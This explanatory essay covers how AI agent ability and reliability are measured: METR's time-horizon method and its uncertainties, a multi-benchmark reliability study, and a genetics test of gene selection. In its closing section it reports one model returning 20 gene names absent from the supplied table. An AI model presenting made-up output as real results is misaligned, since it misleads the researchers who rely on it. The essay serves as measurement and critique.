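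Zhou and colleagues note that most of their participants were not experts, so a specialist would find some of the "hard" questions easy. They also didn't know how often people use each phrasing, and they left out reasoning models and models with tools. In a later document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They describe these hand-picked examples as anecdotal, so the examples are evidence that the problem still exists but don't show how common it is.

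### Timing tasks on people

METR measures a task's difficulty by its length, meaning the time a skilled person takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate.

The current suite has about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR hires people with an average of about five years of relevant experience, times them on the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as √(1 × 4), or 2 hours. For tasks without a usable human time, researchers estimate one.

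A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. With a slope of 0.6, chosen here because it roughly fits that model, the 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1 hour 11 minutes. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

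#### The gap between 50% and 80%

In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. GPT-5 had a similar ratio, with horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) recorded in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth as long as the 50% horizon.

The 80% horizon would be shorter than the 50% horizon even if all tasks of the same length were equally hard. If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, a long task would be like a series of short attempts that must all succeed. The 80% horizon would then be 32% of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5 and nearly 4 hours for Opus 4.6. The measured 80% horizons are much shorter, so something else must make the models fail on short tasks. One likely cause is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty,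 as the GPT-5 results above suggest.

Occasional failures on very easy tasks also widen the gap. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1.2, the curve predicts failure on 0.04% of one-minute tasks. With a slope of 0.6, it predicts 1.9%, so a few real failures on such tasks pull the curve towards the shallower slope. METR (2026) tested this by counting every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Zhou and colleagues also found failures on easy tasks in much older models, though such failures are far rarer now.

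#### How uncertain the horizons are

In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March thought this much too conservative. Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the test suite has few very long tasks, and more of those have guessed rather than measured human completion times.

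That interval mainly reflects the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty. Changing the analysis also shifts the 50% horizon, usually downward.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count all attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes | 9 hours |
| Leave out the tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
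| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, with a range from 0 to 60% |

Almost all of the difference between Opus 4.6's results with and without the public tasks came from five machine-learning tasks, so METR takes it mainly as a sign of how much a few tasks can change the result. The difference could also suggest contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that, like these five, involve making a program or model perform better.

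Errors in the human times matter because METR has probably overestimated the length of many of the longest tasks in the suite. METR found that 80% of individual human times were within about a factor of three of the estimated true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found a bias in the opposite direction, because METR averages only the successful human attempts. Accounting for the failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%.

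Critics also disagree about the 80% horizons. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are about ten times too long, because METR does not model how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Most of METR's own checks instead give longer horizons, and some reasonable curves double the 80% horizon. I would treat an 80% horizon as uncertain by a factor of several in either direction.

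#### What the trend means

The growth rate is more robust than any single horizon. The 2025 paper estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and its abstract put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes. More recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. ErnestScribbler's changes to the treatment of human times moved the doubling time by less than 10%, because an error that affects every horizon in the same proportion leaves the growth rate unchanged. The growth rate would be distorted if the error grew with task length, as could happen if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, whose faster times would make those tasks look too short.

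Doubling a model's time horizon also takes a larger gain in ability at some task lengths than at others. METR models difficulty as a straight-line function of the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models using a flexible curve instead. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in time horizons before Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably came from crossing this flat part of the curve.

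METR cautions that a 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, and an employee who already knew the code would often be faster. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models did worse on messier tasks.

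### Longer tasks and less checkable work

By May 2026, METR's task suite was too easy for the best models. That month METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, even METR's hardest software tasks were too easy to find the limits of Mythos 5. On a separate open-ended research task, however, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

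*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published on November 20. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress was weaker on tasks that call for judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are getting better at designing evaluations. Newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

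Figures from real work inside AI companies are much lower than METR's time horizons. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on the more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that 80% horizons on METR's scale were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The METR figures in that comparison are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured, and have all the uncertainty of the 80% horizons. The companies' internal work is also different in kind from METR's tasks. Still, a gap that large supports METR's warning that a horizon on tidy software tasks shouldn't be read as a horizon for a whole job.

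### Whether agents have become more reliable

A time horizon combines the results of repeated attempts into one success rate, so it doesn't show whether an agent behaves the same way twice. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this consistency separately from the success rate. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from early 2024 models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

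They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers and changes their bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the main analysis used only the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times.

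An agent that succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task has an outcome consistency of (2p − 1)² on that task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The wider consistency score also covers whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources on each run.

**Robustness** is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers paraphrased the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as the format of dates. An agent whose accuracy falls from 60% to 54% scores 0.9.

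**Predictability.** After each task, the agent states how confident it is that it succeeded. The score is 1 minus the average squared error of that confidence. If an agent is 90% confident, its squared error for that task is 0.01 if it succeeded and 0.81 if it failed.

The overall reliability score is the average of the three measures. Rabanser and colleagues keep a fourth, safety, separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

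Reliability rose much less than accuracy over the two years, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and agents could solve far more tasks at least once than they solved every time. Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many still struggled with paraphrased instructions, and the latest models were only modestly better.

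Predictability improved more. Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their real average success rates, especially in Anthropic's models. Telling which individual attempts failed is a separate skill, which generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

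The overall score rose slowly partly because of how the researchers built it. An agent that always fails a task gets the maximum outcome consistency score of 1. If a better model has a 50% chance of success on each attempt, its average consistency score on that task is only 0.2. The average is above 0 because five attempts will sometimes split 4–1 or 5–0 by chance. This may help explain why small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, although Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways. The robustness scores for tool failures and changed formats were already near their maximum, so they had little room to rise.

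These features make the comparison of growth rates less striking, but they don't account for the low consistency of the newest models. An agent that often fails to repeat a success is a problem in unattended work, however researchers calculate the score. The result is limited to two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and one agent program for each.

### Stable answers that are wrong

An agent that fails every time is still consistent. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) gives an example from genetics. Biologists compare the activity of thousands of genes under two conditions, and a program called DESeq2 tests which differences are statistically significant. Riasat gave the program's results table to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and asked them to select genes by stated rules. Each model answered each prompt ten times.

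Riasat compared lists of genes using the Jaccard index, which is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no genes in common. The table shows how well each model's selections agreed with the reference list from DESeq2.

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the clearly significant genes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
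| Select genes under a looser threshold | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Pick the top 20 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On the last task, each model gave the same list in all ten runs. If GPT-5.2's list and the correct list each had 20 genes, its score of 0.14 means that only five of its genes were right. A laboratory that checked the answer by repeating the prompt would not have found the errors.

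Changing the prompt's wording revealed instability that repeating the same prompt had not. Gemini's lists under two versions of one prompt had an index of 0.08, or about three genes in common out of 20, while GPT-5.2's had 0.74 and Claude's were identical. However, one version emphasised statistical significance and the other emphasised effect size. Riasat acknowledges that this may have changed what the models were supposed to prioritise, so the two versions may not have meant the same thing.

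Claude's results suggest a different kind of failure. It scored 0 even on the simplest task, which only requires reading one column, and on another prompt each run returned 20 gene names that were not in the table. Perhaps it never received the table properly, or ignored it and produced plausible names. The scores don't show which happened, and the study used a single dataset, so they are weak evidence about how well Claude handles such data in general. Either way, comparing the names with the table would have exposed the error on the first run, and a few lines of code could have done the simplest selection exactly.
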